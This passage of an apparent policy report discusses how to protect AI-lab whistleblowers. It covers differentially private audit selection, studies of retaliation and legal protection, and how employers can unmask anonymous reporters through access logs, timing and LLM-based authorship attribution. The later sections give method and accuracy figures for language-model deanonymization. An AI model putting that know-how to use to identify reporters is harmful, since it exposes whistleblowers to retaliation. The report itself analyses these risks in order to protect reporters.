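By the standard of differential privacy, the garbling in Bangladesh is weak. When a worker changes her answer from "no" to "yes", the probability of a recorded complaint rises from 20% to 100%, so δ is 0.8. Much of her protection depends on the manager not knowing who else complained, but differential privacy has to hold even against someone who already knows almost everything.

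*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) applies the definition to investigations. In its model, an auditor receives reports in confidence and, at fixed intervals, picks one company to audit. The adversary is the audited company, which knows how the auditor chooses and sees every choice. In the worst case, it also knows about every other report and is unsure only whether one particular report exists. A laboratory where three people knew about a cancelled test may be close to this worst case.

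They set ε to zero and apply a single δ to the whole sequence of audits, so the company can't learn more by watching for longer. Suppose δ = 0.1 and the company blames Ana if auditors arrive in the month after the cancelled test. If auditors would have come that month half the time without a report from her, this rule blames her 50% of the time when she didn't report and at most 60% of the time when she did.

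Richter and Kusner also prove a limit on how much the audits can improve the company's guess about whether Ana reported. If the company thought there was a 50% chance that she had, it would have been right half the time, and the audits can raise that to at most 55%. If it thought the chance was only 10%, it would already have been right 90% of the time by assuming that she hadn't, and the audits can raise that to at most 91%. The improvement is never more than δ times the initial probability that she reported or the initial probability that she didn't, whichever is smaller, so it never exceeds δ/2.

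This only limits how often the company guesses correctly. An auditor who gave the company the complete file of reports one time in ten, and nothing otherwise, would also satisfy δ = 0.1. A regulator choosing a scheme should therefore also check how much suspicion a single audit could create.

### Why ignoring reports at random works badly

The simplest way to meet the guarantee is to adapt Warner's method to the auditor. With probability p, the auditor ignores the reports and picks a company at random. Otherwise, the auditor picks the company with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that this method can never beat purely random auditing by more than δ.

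An example with two companies shows why. With no reports, the auditor picks each company with probability 50%. If there is one report about company A and the auditor ignores reports with probability p, it picks A with probability (1 − p) + p/2, which is (1 − p)/2 higher than before. For δ = 0.1, this increase can't exceed 0.1, so p must be at least 0.8. The auditor will then audit the wrong company at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% if it tossed a coin.

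Once a company is in the lead, more reports don't make an audit of it more likely, because this method considers only which company has the most reports. A company that leads by 1,000 reports has the same chance of an audit as one that leads by a single report. To hide any single report, the auditor has to ignore the size of the lead.

### Noisy counters

Richter and Kusner's alternative adds noise to the number of reports, so that a large lead can still show through:

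1. The auditor keeps a count of reports about each company.
2. Before each audit, software adds random noise to every count. The noise follows a bell curve centred on zero.
3. The auditor visits the company with the highest noisy count.
4. That company's count goes back to zero and its noise starts afresh. The other counts carry on.

The auditor doesn't publish the counts, so the companies see only which of them are audited. Resetting a company's count after an audit makes sense if the audit deals with the concerns already reported. It also means that reports made about the company before the audit no longer affect which companies are chosen.

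The amount of noise depends on δ and on the number of audits. A report can affect several choices of which company to audit before its own company is chosen, and the noise has to hide the report in all of them. One simple method adds fresh noise to the total each time. For 12 audits and δ = 0.1, that noise needs a standard deviation of about 13.8 reports from the start. Another method adds noise to each period's new reports and then sums the results, so the standard deviation of the noise in the total starts at 4.0 reports and reaches 13.8 by the twelfth audit.

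Richter and Kusner use a compromise from earlier research on private counting. Each noisy total reuses some of the noise from earlier totals, with weights of 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on. The standard deviation of each new piece of noise is

σ = M ÷ (2 × Φ⁻¹((1 + δ)/2)).

M is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 12 audits, the squared weights add up to 1.851, so M is 1.360. For δ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.55) is 0.1257. The noise at the first audit therefore has a standard deviation of 1.360 ÷ (2 × 0.1257), or about 5.4 reports per company. For a company that goes unaudited, the standard deviation would grow to about 7.4 by the twelfth audit.

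With two companies, the auditor picks the wrong one if the difference between their noise outweighs the real lead. That difference has a standard deviation of 5.41 × √2, or about 7.7 reports. At the first audit, the chances of a wrong choice are as follows:

| Lead of the company with more reports | Noisy counters | Ignoring reports at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 45% | 40–48% |
| 5 reports | 26% | 40–48% |
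| 10 reports | 10% | 40–48% |
| 20 reports | 0.5% | 40–48% |

The last column is a range because Richter and Kusner prove limits on the best possible setting without finding it exactly. Their method may be no better than the simple one when the lead is one report, but it almost always picks the right company when the lead is 20.

Planning for 1,000 audits instead of 12 raises the noise at the first audit only from 5.4 to 7.2 reports. In Richter and Kusner's simulations of a steady stream of reports, the noisy counters did nearly as well as an auditor who ignored privacy and always visited the company with the most reports. The simple method left many more reports waiting. Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits, so it is unknown how well the noisy counters would work if reports arrived in bursts after a news story, or if a rival company filed 20 false ones.

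### When there is only one report

The first row of the table matters most for AI. Perhaps three people know that a laboratory cut short a biological-weapons test, and Ana may be the only one willing to report it. NASA's aviation scheme, by contrast, receives so many reports that a lead of 20 would not be unusual.

With two companies and no other reports, her report raises the chance that the auditor visits her laboratory first from 50% to 55%. With five companies, the chance rises from 20% to about 25%. Either increase is small for someone who risked her career to stop a dangerous release.

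For δ = 0.1, the guarantee itself means that one report can raise the chance of an audit by at most ten percentage points, so a better algorithm can't solve this problem. If an auditor reacts strongly to one report, the audit reveals that the report exists.

Counting a very serious report as 20 ordinary ones would not help either, because Ana could then change the count by 20 and the auditor would need 20 times as much noise to hide her. Accepting a higher δ for serious reports instead would give the weakest protection to the people with the most alarming information.

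A garbled survey can help a lone witness more if the system fixes the number of invented answers. Suppose a regulator asks all 200 employees of a laboratory whether they have seen a manager cut short a safety test, and the system sets 40 answers to "yes" in advance. If Ana alone says "yes", there is an 80% chance that her answer is not one of those 40. In that case the regulator would see 41 "yes" answers and know that someone had complained, but not which of the 41 people it was.

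However, the regulator would not know which test she meant unless the survey gave her a place to explain, and software would struggle to invent 40 equally convincing accounts to hide hers among. One employee who misunderstood the question would also produce a total of 41. In Bangladesh, nearly one worker in eleven got a test question wrong.

### What the guarantee does not cover

Richter and Kusner assume that the auditor can be trusted with the real reports. A leak of those reports, or a court order for them, would bypass the noise. Richter and Kusner note that randomising each report before it reaches the auditor could remove the need for trust, but that approach has the weaknesses of Warner's method.

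A more ordinary problem is that the guarantee covers only one report, and each further report from the same person adds another δ. With δ = 0.1, someone who files five reports has a total δ of 0.5, and the company's guesses about whether they reported could become up to 25 percentage points more accurate. To limit that gain to 5 points, the auditor would have to set δ at 0.02. The noise would then rise to about 27 reports per company, and with two companies, the auditor would choose the wrong one 30% of the time even when the other led by 20 reports.

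Some whistleblowers raise the same problem repeatedly, as the technologist at the Department of Veterans Affairs did. An auditor could treat all of one person's reports about a problem as a single report, but would have to know which reports came from the same person, which is difficult if they are anonymous.

The guarantee also covers only the choice of whom to audit. If auditors arrive at Ana's laboratory and ask for the records of one test on 3 March, the possibility that they came by chance no longer protects the reporter. Richter and Kusner warn that a narrow audit can expose the reporter, as can access logs and whatever else the company already knows. The auditors could instead ask for every safety test from that quarter and read the one they care about among them. This would take more time but reveal less about the report.

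Finally, deniability helps only if the employer wants to be reasonably sure before punishing someone. Suppose the laboratory, one of two companies, thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana reported. With the noisy counters, an audit raises that estimate to about 52.5%. A manager who was willing to punish her at 50% would probably still do so. Deniability also requires managers to believe that some audits are random. If they assume that every audit follows a complaint, they will look for the person who complained even when nobody did.

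### Audits on a timetable

Auditing every company on a schedule is a simpler way to keep investigations from exposing reporters. If the auditor would have come in May regardless of any reports, a visit in May doesn't reveal whether anyone reported. The choice of company then has a δ of zero without added noise.

This is practical when there are few companies, since an auditor who makes 12 visits a year could see each of five frontier developers at least twice. Noisy counters are more useful when there are many more targets than audits. That could happen even with five developers because, as Richter and Kusner point out, a target can be a single product, team or safety process within a company.

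Scheduled auditors can still use reports to decide what to look at. If Ana reports an incomplete biological-weapons test, the auditor can examine the biological-weapons tests at all five developers in that round, much as a reporting hub could send all of them the same question. All five, including Ana's laboratory, would notice the unusual interest in those tests.

Companies can prepare for a visit they know is coming, so it helps to draw the dates at random in advance and keep them secret. Delay is harder to deal with. If an auditor visits five companies in turn, one each month, a report that arrives the day after a company's audit could wait five months for the next one. If Ana's laboratory plans to release the model next week, the auditor has to go at once, and Ana needs to be told before she reports that the visit may point to her as the source.

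## How often reporters are punished and whether protection changes that

Ana's risk depends on what her laboratory would do if it guessed that she was the source. She would need random audits or a codename less if employers seldom punished reporters, or if the law reliably stopped them. Evidence from other industries suggests that punishment is common and that protection helps most when an employer faces heavy penalties for violating it. But studies of protection mostly count reports or injuries, which are only indirect signs of whether retaliation has become rarer.

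### Why estimates range from 44% to over 90%

The lowest estimate of retaliation covers the broadest group of reporters. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites a 2017 survey by the ethics organisation ECI in which 44% of people who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation. A survey like this can include someone who told a supervisor about a padded expense claim and heard no more about it.

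People who end up in court are a different group. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) read the filings from whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law that offers rewards, for 897 employees who had first complained inside their companies. About 80% described some retaliation. Their companies had fired 37% of them, harassed 16%, threatened 10% and demoted 6%.

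Dey and colleagues also cite two older sources with even higher rates. One is a study of 17 employees who exposed corporate fraud. The other is a review of complaints by two advocacy groups, which hear mainly from people who need help.

| Group | What counted as retaliation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed employees who had reported misconduct | Whatever the employee regarded as retaliation | 44% |
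| 30 well-known whistleblowers | Any retaliation described in public sources | 57–67% |
| 897 employees who complained internally and later sued | Any retaliation described in the lawsuit | About 80% |
| 17 employees who exposed corporate fraud | Dismissal, quitting under duress or significantly changed duties | 82% |
| People whose complaints reached two advocacy groups | Reprisals or threats | Over 90% |

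Retaliation itself makes people more likely to appear in the later rows. Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem and their employers punish 200 of them, or 20%. If half of the punished employees later sue but only 5% of the others do, the lawsuits will come from 100 employees who were punished and 40 who weren't. A researcher who read only the lawsuits would find a retaliation rate of 71%. Something like this does seem to happen. Dey and colleagues cite a smaller study of such lawsuits in which few of the whistleblowers had set out to sue, and the company's response to their internal report eventually led them to do so.

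Nearly all of these figures also rely on the reporter's own account. Someone suing an employer has a reason to describe every slight as retaliation. But reporters can also miss retaliation, since an employee may never learn that a manager blocked her promotion. Surveys of employed people may also miss those who lost a job and didn't find another.

The 44% figure is probably the most relevant of these for an ordinary employee wondering whether to tell a manager about a problem. An engineer who takes a serious allegation to a prosecutor is more like the people who sued.

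### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

The second row of the table comes from Beri and Baker, who drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent up to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports.

The study found retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule it out in three more, so it puts the rate at 57–67%. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust termination (20–30%). Four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Whistleblowing damaged 43–57% of careers and helped 17–30%.

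With only 30 cases, chance could move the 57% by about 18 percentage points in either direction. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The lists contain famous people whose reports had some effect, so they leave out employees whose companies frightened them into giving up. This makes retaliation look rarer than it is. The lists also leave out employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the fault, because that rarely makes the news, and this makes retaliation look more common than it is. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

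All four who sought anonymity got it at first, but two later lost it: Chelsea Manning, who leaked documents to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked to The Intercept.

At least 43% of the 30 reporters feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their reports. All of them reported anyway, so these figures can't show how many other people stayed quiet for the same reasons.

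### Intending to report and reporting

A 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined the results of earlier studies, separating whether people said they would report from whether they actually did. Richter and Kusner cite it as evidence that people who perceive a greater threat of retaliation are less likely to intend to report. But the meta-analysis also found that personal and workplace factors were more closely related to intentions than to actions.

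That gap makes it risky to judge a law by asking employees whether it would encourage them to report, since someone who only imagines reporting doesn't have to face a manager afterward. It is better to find a change that made retaliation less harmful to some workers and then count how often they reported.

### When losing a job costs less

Unemployment benefits don't stop employers from firing people, but they make being fired less harmful. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in these benefits in the United States and found that workers then filed more safety complaints. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not mainly false alarms. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This makes fear of retaliation a more convincing explanation than,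 say, a general rise in complaining.

A seminar summary of the research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No such law exists, so this figure is projected from what workers did when benefits rose. It also suggests that many people stay silent for other reasons. Heese and Leonelli cite a survey of almost 4,000 employees in which about half thought regulators were unwilling or unable to act against companies.

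Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied a change in the opposite direction, when North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance by 50% after the 2008 financial crisis. Sexual harassment charges then became more than 30% more selective, meaning a larger share had merit. This is probably because victims with weaker cases stopped coming forward.

Agencies will reject some of the complaints that protection brings in, which complicates the case for protection a little. But a complaint can be true even when the evidence for it is weak, as when a victim has no witness or an engineer saw a test result that her manager has since deleted.

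Unemployment benefits would help an AI researcher much less than a factory worker, because they replace only a small part of a very high salary and none of the lost shares. A fund that paid reporters' salaries while they looked for work might have a similar effect, but it would be expensive.

Telling workers where to complain also helps, but apparently only where they feel safe enough to complain. Heese and Leonelli studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, which usually issues a press release when it fines a company more than $40,000. They compared areas where a fine was somewhat above this threshold with areas in the same state where a fine in the same industry was below it. Across 554 press releases, tips about nearby companies in the same industry rose by about 15%, then returned to normal after six months.

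The increase was concentrated in states where many workers belong to unions. Heese and Leonelli attribute this to unions reducing the fear of retaliation. This part of the result is only suggestive, because unions have many other effects and highly unionised states differ from others in many ways.

### Protection with strong and weak penalties

*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) tested the effect of changes to retaliation law. American employers can normally dismiss people for any reason. Starting in the 1970s, state courts made an exception that let workers sue if their employer fired them for claiming compensation for an injury or, later, for whistleblowing. Fifteen states had some form of the exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990.

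States adopted the exception at different times, so Johnson and colleagues could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet. They measured serious injuries by counting the inspections that OSHA must carry out after a worker dies or an accident puts at least three in hospital. The exception reduced injury rates by 11–13%. The reduction was clear within a year and lasted at least five years. Before adoption, injuries had not been falling faster in the adopting states than in the others.

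This is the best evidence that legal protection works, partly because it includes a benefit that wouldn't show up in a count of reports. An employer who knows that workers can safely complain may repair a machine before anyone needs to complain. But the exception also protected injured workers who claimed compensation, so the whole effect can't be attributed to whistleblowing. The effect was also much larger at unionised employers.

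State legislatures also passed whistleblower laws, but these reduced injuries less than the courts' exception did. In the simplest comparison, the laws reduced injuries by about 8%, but that result weakened under some of the other methods Johnson and colleagues tried. The laws had a larger effect in states that imposed heavier penalties. Workers who sued under the courts' exception could win punitive damages, which can be very large, but only a few of the statutes allowed them. California's SB 53 imposes only small fines for retaliation, so it may also have little effect unless the threat of a lawsuit deters employers.

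### What people lose when they seek a reward

Rewards compensate people for a risk that remains. Using data on 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012, Dey and colleagues studied the effect of three appeals-court rulings that raised the expected payout for whistleblowers in some parts of the country. Courts bound by the rulings received 6.9% more lawsuits. The government investigated cases there for longer and a slightly larger share settled, which suggests the money did not attract mostly worthless claims. Employees were also no less likely to tell their company first.

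Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 (7.3–8.6%) lower, and the gap was still there ten years later. The researchers used the median income of each person's neighbourhood in place of their actual pay, so someone who lost half their salary but kept their house would appear to have lost nothing.

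The average expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover a $6,500 annual loss for more than 21 years. But this average combines a few large payments with many cases that paid nothing. Fewer than 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, and successful whistleblowers waited four years on average for their money. Dey and colleagues' *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a short summary of the study, reports that rank-and-file employees bore most of the losses, while managers seemed to lose little.

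Dey and colleagues also found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. They had taken about a year on average to find a new job, and for 52% it was at least as good as the old one. These figures are more encouraging than Beri and Baker's, though people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile. About 35% had moved to a different industry. An accountant can do that fairly easily, but a specialist in testing AI models for dangerous abilities would have to give up most of the work her expertise is valuable for.

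### How retaliation complaints end

Employees who lose their jobs in retaliation for reporting can complain to OSHA, which investigates such complaints under about 25 federal laws. One of these is the aviation law whose rules of proof the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would copy. The table totals OSHA's published outcomes for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

| Outcome | All laws | Workplace safety law | Aviation law |
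|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA finds for the employee | 1.1% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| The parties settle | 24.0% | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| OSHA dismisses the complaint | 56.9% | 53.8% | 68.2% |
| The employee withdraws it | 16.3% | 18.9% | 12.4% |
| The employee takes it to court instead | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Number of decisions | 19,003 | 12,957 | 484 |

About one employee in four got something, almost always through a settlement. The figures don't show how much they got. A settlement could be two years' pay and the old job back, or a few weeks' pay and a neutral reference.

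Aviation workers won outright more often than people who complained under the workplace safety law, but they settled less often, and fewer of them got anything overall. The complaints may have differed in strength, so the aviation rules could still be useful, but these results suggest that copying them would not by itself make most AI whistleblowers win.

A dismissed complaint doesn't show that the employer behaved well, because the investigation may have been poor. In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general found 80% of OSHA's retaliation investigations inadequate, according to *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program* by PEER, an advocacy group for public employees. Investigators had often skipped basic steps such as interviewing witnesses. That finding is old, but the caseload of OSHA's whistleblower staff has since grown. *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower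 Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, reports that the staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. New cases rose from 3,243 to 3,352 over the same period, so the number per employee grew from about 22 to 29.

The government's 2027 budget proposal would move 38 of those 114 people to a new office that handles every retaliation law except the workplace safety law. If Congress passed the AI bill, complaints under it would probably go to that office.

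Federal employees such as the technologist at the Department of Veterans Affairs can go to a separate agency, the Office of Special Counsel. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* records 9,820 new cases, 57% more than the year before, and a staff of about 123. The office obtained 397 favourable outcomes in cases about improper treatment of employees. These figures do not give a success rate, because the new cases include other matters, such as illegal political activity by officials.

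### Delay, motive and a small field

A remedy for retaliation does little to prevent harm if it arrives years later, when an AI model could have gone through several generations. Workers have only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint under the workplace safety law, according to a guide in the National Law Review, but winning a retaliation case can take years. In October 2024, OSHA announced that a judge had ordered the railway company CSX to reinstate two employees and pay $453,000. CSX had fired them after they raised safety concerns in 2017.

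Proving the employer's motive is hard under any statute, and judges may make it harder for some people than others. Temple University's *The Whistleblower Perception Problem in Judicial Imagination and Treatment* describes research by Leora Eisenstadt and Jennifer Pacella, who found that courts often praise employees who report fraud but are sceptical of those who report workplace discrimination. They attribute the difference more to judges' attitudes than to the wording of the laws. Judges' views of an engineer who warns about a disaster that hasn't happened are hard to predict.

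The law is weakest against punishment that involves no formal decision. Heese and Leonelli list ostracism, exclusion from key decisions and blacklisting among the forms of retaliation. Ana may be able to show a court her calendar if her colleagues stop inviting her to meetings. But if a hiring manager at another laboratory ignores her application because a friend said she was difficult, she has no evidence and may not even know it happened. Beri and Baker point out that the AI industry is close-knit, so this kind of news spreads easily.

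Publicity sometimes counters retaliation when the law doesn't. *When whistleblower retaliation backfires* (Kenny and Gaffney, 2025) examines how whistleblowers at Amazon used the company's aggressive retaliation against it. OpenAI also backed down over Daniel Kokotajlo's shares after journalists covered the story. But an unknown contractor may be unable to attract attention, and publicity requires the reporter to give up any remaining privacy.

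In the survey of almost 4,000 employees, 59% believed that their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously. A worker who trusts neither the law nor the anonymous channel will probably say nothing. However, the garment workers in Bangladesh complained more when a survey gave them deniability.

### What would settle the question for AI workers

None of these studies sampled AI workers. The disputes at OpenAI, Mayo Clinic and the Department of Veterans Affairs show how retaliation might happen in AI, but not how often, because employees who report a fault and carry on working seldom make the news. AI specialists may be safer than the people in these studies because their skills are scarce and in demand, or they may be in more danger because only a few companies do the most advanced work.

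A useful study would start with everyone who raised a concern, before anyone knew how the employer would respond. It would follow them for several years and compare their pay, shares, promotions and next jobs with those of similar colleagues who had stayed silent. Company records could supply some of this data, but anonymous channels could not, because they don't identify reporters. Researchers would need to recruit reporters in confidence.

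A study would need about 370 reporters before a new law and another 370 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the retaliation rate from 44% to 34%. Reaching those numbers would probably require combining data from many companies over several years.

Even a large study could mislead if it compared only the overall rates of retaliation before and after a law. Suppose 100 people a year report problems at well-run companies, where the risk of retaliation is 10%, and 10 people report at hostile companies, where it is 80%. Eighteen of the 110 suffer retaliation, or 16%. A new law then halves both risks, and 60 people at the hostile companies now dare to report, up from 10. Of the 160 reporters, 29 suffer retaliation, or 18%, so the overall rate has risen even though the law made every reporter safer.

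Researchers therefore have to compare people in similar positions. SB 53 makes this possible because it protects employees but not contractors, who sometimes do the same work. Researchers could ask both groups, in confidence, whether they had seen a danger, whether they had reported it and what happened next. If employees became more willing to report and suffered less for it, while contractors saw no such change, that would be good evidence for relying on legal rights. If both groups fared equally badly, AI workers would have more reason to keep their names hidden.

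## Whether a hidden reporter can still be identified

In the survey of almost 4,000 employees, most expected that an anonymous report would be traced to them. Whether they are right depends on what evidence the employer has. The employer can check who knew the facts in the report, what the company's computers recorded, what each person was doing when the report arrived, and whose writing it resembles. Any one of these usually leaves several suspects, but together they may leave only one. Language models have recently made it much easier to compare writing.

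### Who knew the facts

Investigators can often narrow the list of suspects mostly by checking who had access to the facts. They could identify Reality Winner, who worked for a contractor of the National Security Agency (NSA), without analyzing her writing. Winner printed a classified report in May 2017 and mailed it to The Intercept. According to the FBI's affidavit, the NSA checked its records and found that six people had printed the report. It then searched their work computers, and only Winner's showed email contact with the news outlet. One of those emails was apparently about a podcast.

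OpenAI reportedly uses AI for this kind of search. Stephanie Palazzolo of *The Information* wrote in February 2026 that the company's security staff feed the text of a news story about OpenAI into a special version of ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, this version can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It suggests which files or channels contain the published information and lists who could open them.

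The story relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. But the task is mostly searching and cross-checking, which language models do well. The same method would work on a regulator's letter or an entry in an incident database.

Companies can also reduce the number of people who know something. *OpenAI tightens the screws on security to keep away prying eyes* summarises a Financial Times story about "information tenting" at OpenAI, a policy that limits who knows about sensitive projects. The company was trying to stop competitors from copying its work, which is a reasonable aim. But if 12 people know about a safety test instead of 300, anyone among them who reports a problem with it has an anonymity set of 12.

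### What the computers recorded

According to Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026), the modern workplace is "more heavily documented" than it used to be, though many companies assume they will never find the source of a leak. Company systems can record who opened, copied, searched for or printed a file. An employer can also prepare for a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of a document. If one copy says "large" where the others say "big", a leaked quotation containing that word shows whose copy it came from. Retyping the document removes hidden data and odd spacing but leaves the identifying word in place.

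Some employers collect far more than access logs. IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta paused an AI-training programme that gathered data on its staff, after employees objected. A company that keeps such data to train a model could also search it to identify someone who reported a harm.

A criminal case involving OpenAI shows how the things a person looks up can become evidence. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model* that on 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in the company's offices. Prosecutors say the engineer used a workplace tool and his spouse's chatbot account to learn how to build and conceal such devices, according to Cross (2026) in *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats*. These are allegations, and they concern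 bugging a room, not reporting a harm. But an employee who asks a chatbot at work how to report her company safely would leave a similar record.

### When the report arrived

Timing can help identify a sender even if nobody can read the message. In December 2013 a Harvard student emailed hoax bomb threats through Tor. According to the FBI's affidavit, the university found that he had connected to Tor over its wireless network in the hours before the emails arrived, and he confessed when agents questioned him.

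Timing can hint at who filed a complaint, for example if the reporter files it the day after a tense meeting or goes quiet on Slack for the hour it takes to write. An audit soon after a complaint can also be a clue, so some auditors might choose their targets partly at random. Waiting a few weeks to report helps because more people may learn the facts in the meantime, but it is a bad idea if the company is about to release a dangerous model.

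### Finding a person from what they write

Investigators have compared writing styles for a long time, but they usually needed a suspect first. Language models can now suggest one.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an AI agent that could search the web. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. Software summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames and links, and the agent then tried to identify the person. It identified 226 of them, or 67%, named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for almost all the others. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

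These people had put their real names on their accounts, so they had probably not been careful about what they revealed. Lermen and colleagues warn that the profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should apply better to real cases, because a cautious attacker can decline to guess when the evidence is weak.

Another of their tests is closer to reporting. Anthropic had removed some identifying details from interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, then published them. The agent examined the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and named 11, nine of them apparently correctly. The researchers had to check the matches by hand and can't be sure of them. Even so, the test shows the risk of describing one's own work, since the description can be matched to a published paper that lists its authors.

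The agent relied heavily on facts about people's lives and careers. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models much less help. Each model had to name the author of a single text without web access, a list of suspects or samples of anyone's writing.

Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews of research papers, written by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer 55% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so 49% of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the test that anyone can download, did so 5% of the time.

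On a sample of 2,000 of the reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy at naming the reviewer rose from 55% to 76% when it could choose from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. The model therefore got about nine in ten right among reviews whose author was on the list.

The model was much worse at identifying people it knew little about. Desai and colleagues separately gave Fable 5.2 each reviewer's name and asked it to rate how familiar it was with that person from 0 to 3. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Obscurity may not protect people forever, though. In a test on Reddit comments, the model named about 8% of unfamiliar users when allowed the maximum amount of reasoning.

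In tests on recent public writing, including reviews, short stories and Reddit comments, 87% of its answers were right when it gave a confidence of at least 25%. An employer could discard answers below that level and look closely at the rest.

The subject of a text was rarely enough to identify its author. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, compared with 28% when it saw the whole review. When Fable 5.2 was right, its explanations tended to mention technical reasoning and earlier research. Reviewers who cited their own papers were correctly identified in 80% of their reviews, compared with 17% of the other reviews. An engineer takes a similar risk if her report repeats an argument from her blog.

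### Why AI researchers are easy to find

Many AI researchers closely resemble the ICML reviewers, and some are the same people. They publish papers, comment on each other's work and post online under their own names, so a model may already associate them with particular arguments and writing habits. Their employer has a complete staff list, and an outsider can compile a rough one from professional networking sites and the names on the company's papers.

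*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows the value of such a list. The paper tested an agent that tried to identify who wrote news articles, starting by naming 20 possible authors. These included the right person only 1.2% of the time when the agent relied on web search and the model's own knowledge, but 78% of the time when it had a database of authors and their earlier articles. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026. A company's archive of emails and Slack messages could serve as a similar database, and it would cover people who have never published anything.

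Contractors and data workers usually have little public writing that a model could use to identify them. This gives some protection to people whom whistleblower laws often leave out, unless their employer has kept many of their messages.

Close colleagues are also harder to tell apart than strangers. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, asked a model to choose a paper's author from five researchers, given only the title and abstract. The model was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and 11% for 20 graduate researchers who tried the same task.

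When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist averaged about two names and included the author 84% of the time. When the candidates worked on very similar problems, the shortlist grew to almost three names and included the author only about half the time. People who ran a safety test together would probably be similarly hard to tell apart, since they share a subject and much of its vocabulary.

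Neither Lermen and colleagues nor Desai and colleagues tested whistleblower reports. A report may be shorter and drier than a peer review, and its author may be trying to disguise the writing. In the tests on short stories, Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. But an employer knows who had access to the facts and may be choosing from 12 people instead of 3,672. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

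### How strong a match really is

A match in writing style means little without knowing how many other people could have written the report. Suppose Ana's laboratory knows that one of 12 people reported the cancelled biological-weapons test, and has no reason to suspect one more than another. It then compares the report with their writing and finds that the text is 20 times more likely if Ana wrote it than if any one of the others did.

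If Ana is 20 times as likely as each of the other 11 people to have written the report, the probability that she wrote it is 20/(20 + 11), or 65%. If 300 people, including Ana, could have written it, the probability is 20/(20 + 299), or 6%.

| People who could have written the report | No writing evidence | Writing 4 times likelier from Ana | Writing 20 times likelier from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
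| 3 | 33% | 67% | 91% |
| 12 | 8% | 27% | 65% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1% | 6% |

The ratios of 4 and 20 are invented, because the studies measured how often a model named the right author, not how much a match should change an employer's mind. The table still shows why it matters how many people had access to the facts, since the same writing barely raises suspicion when 300 people had access but is close to decisive when only three did.

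Other evidence can multiply the suspicion. The laboratory's logs might also be five times more likely to look as they do if Ana was the reporter than if someone else was. She would then have 100 points against 11, and the probability that she was the reporter would rise to 90%.

This calculation works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a model picked Ana because the report discusses biological-weapons testing and she has published on the subject. All 12 suspects work on that subject, which is why they are suspects. The laboratory would be counting the same fact twice, so the match should raise its suspicion of her much less than the model's answer suggests.

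### When the employer picks the wrong person

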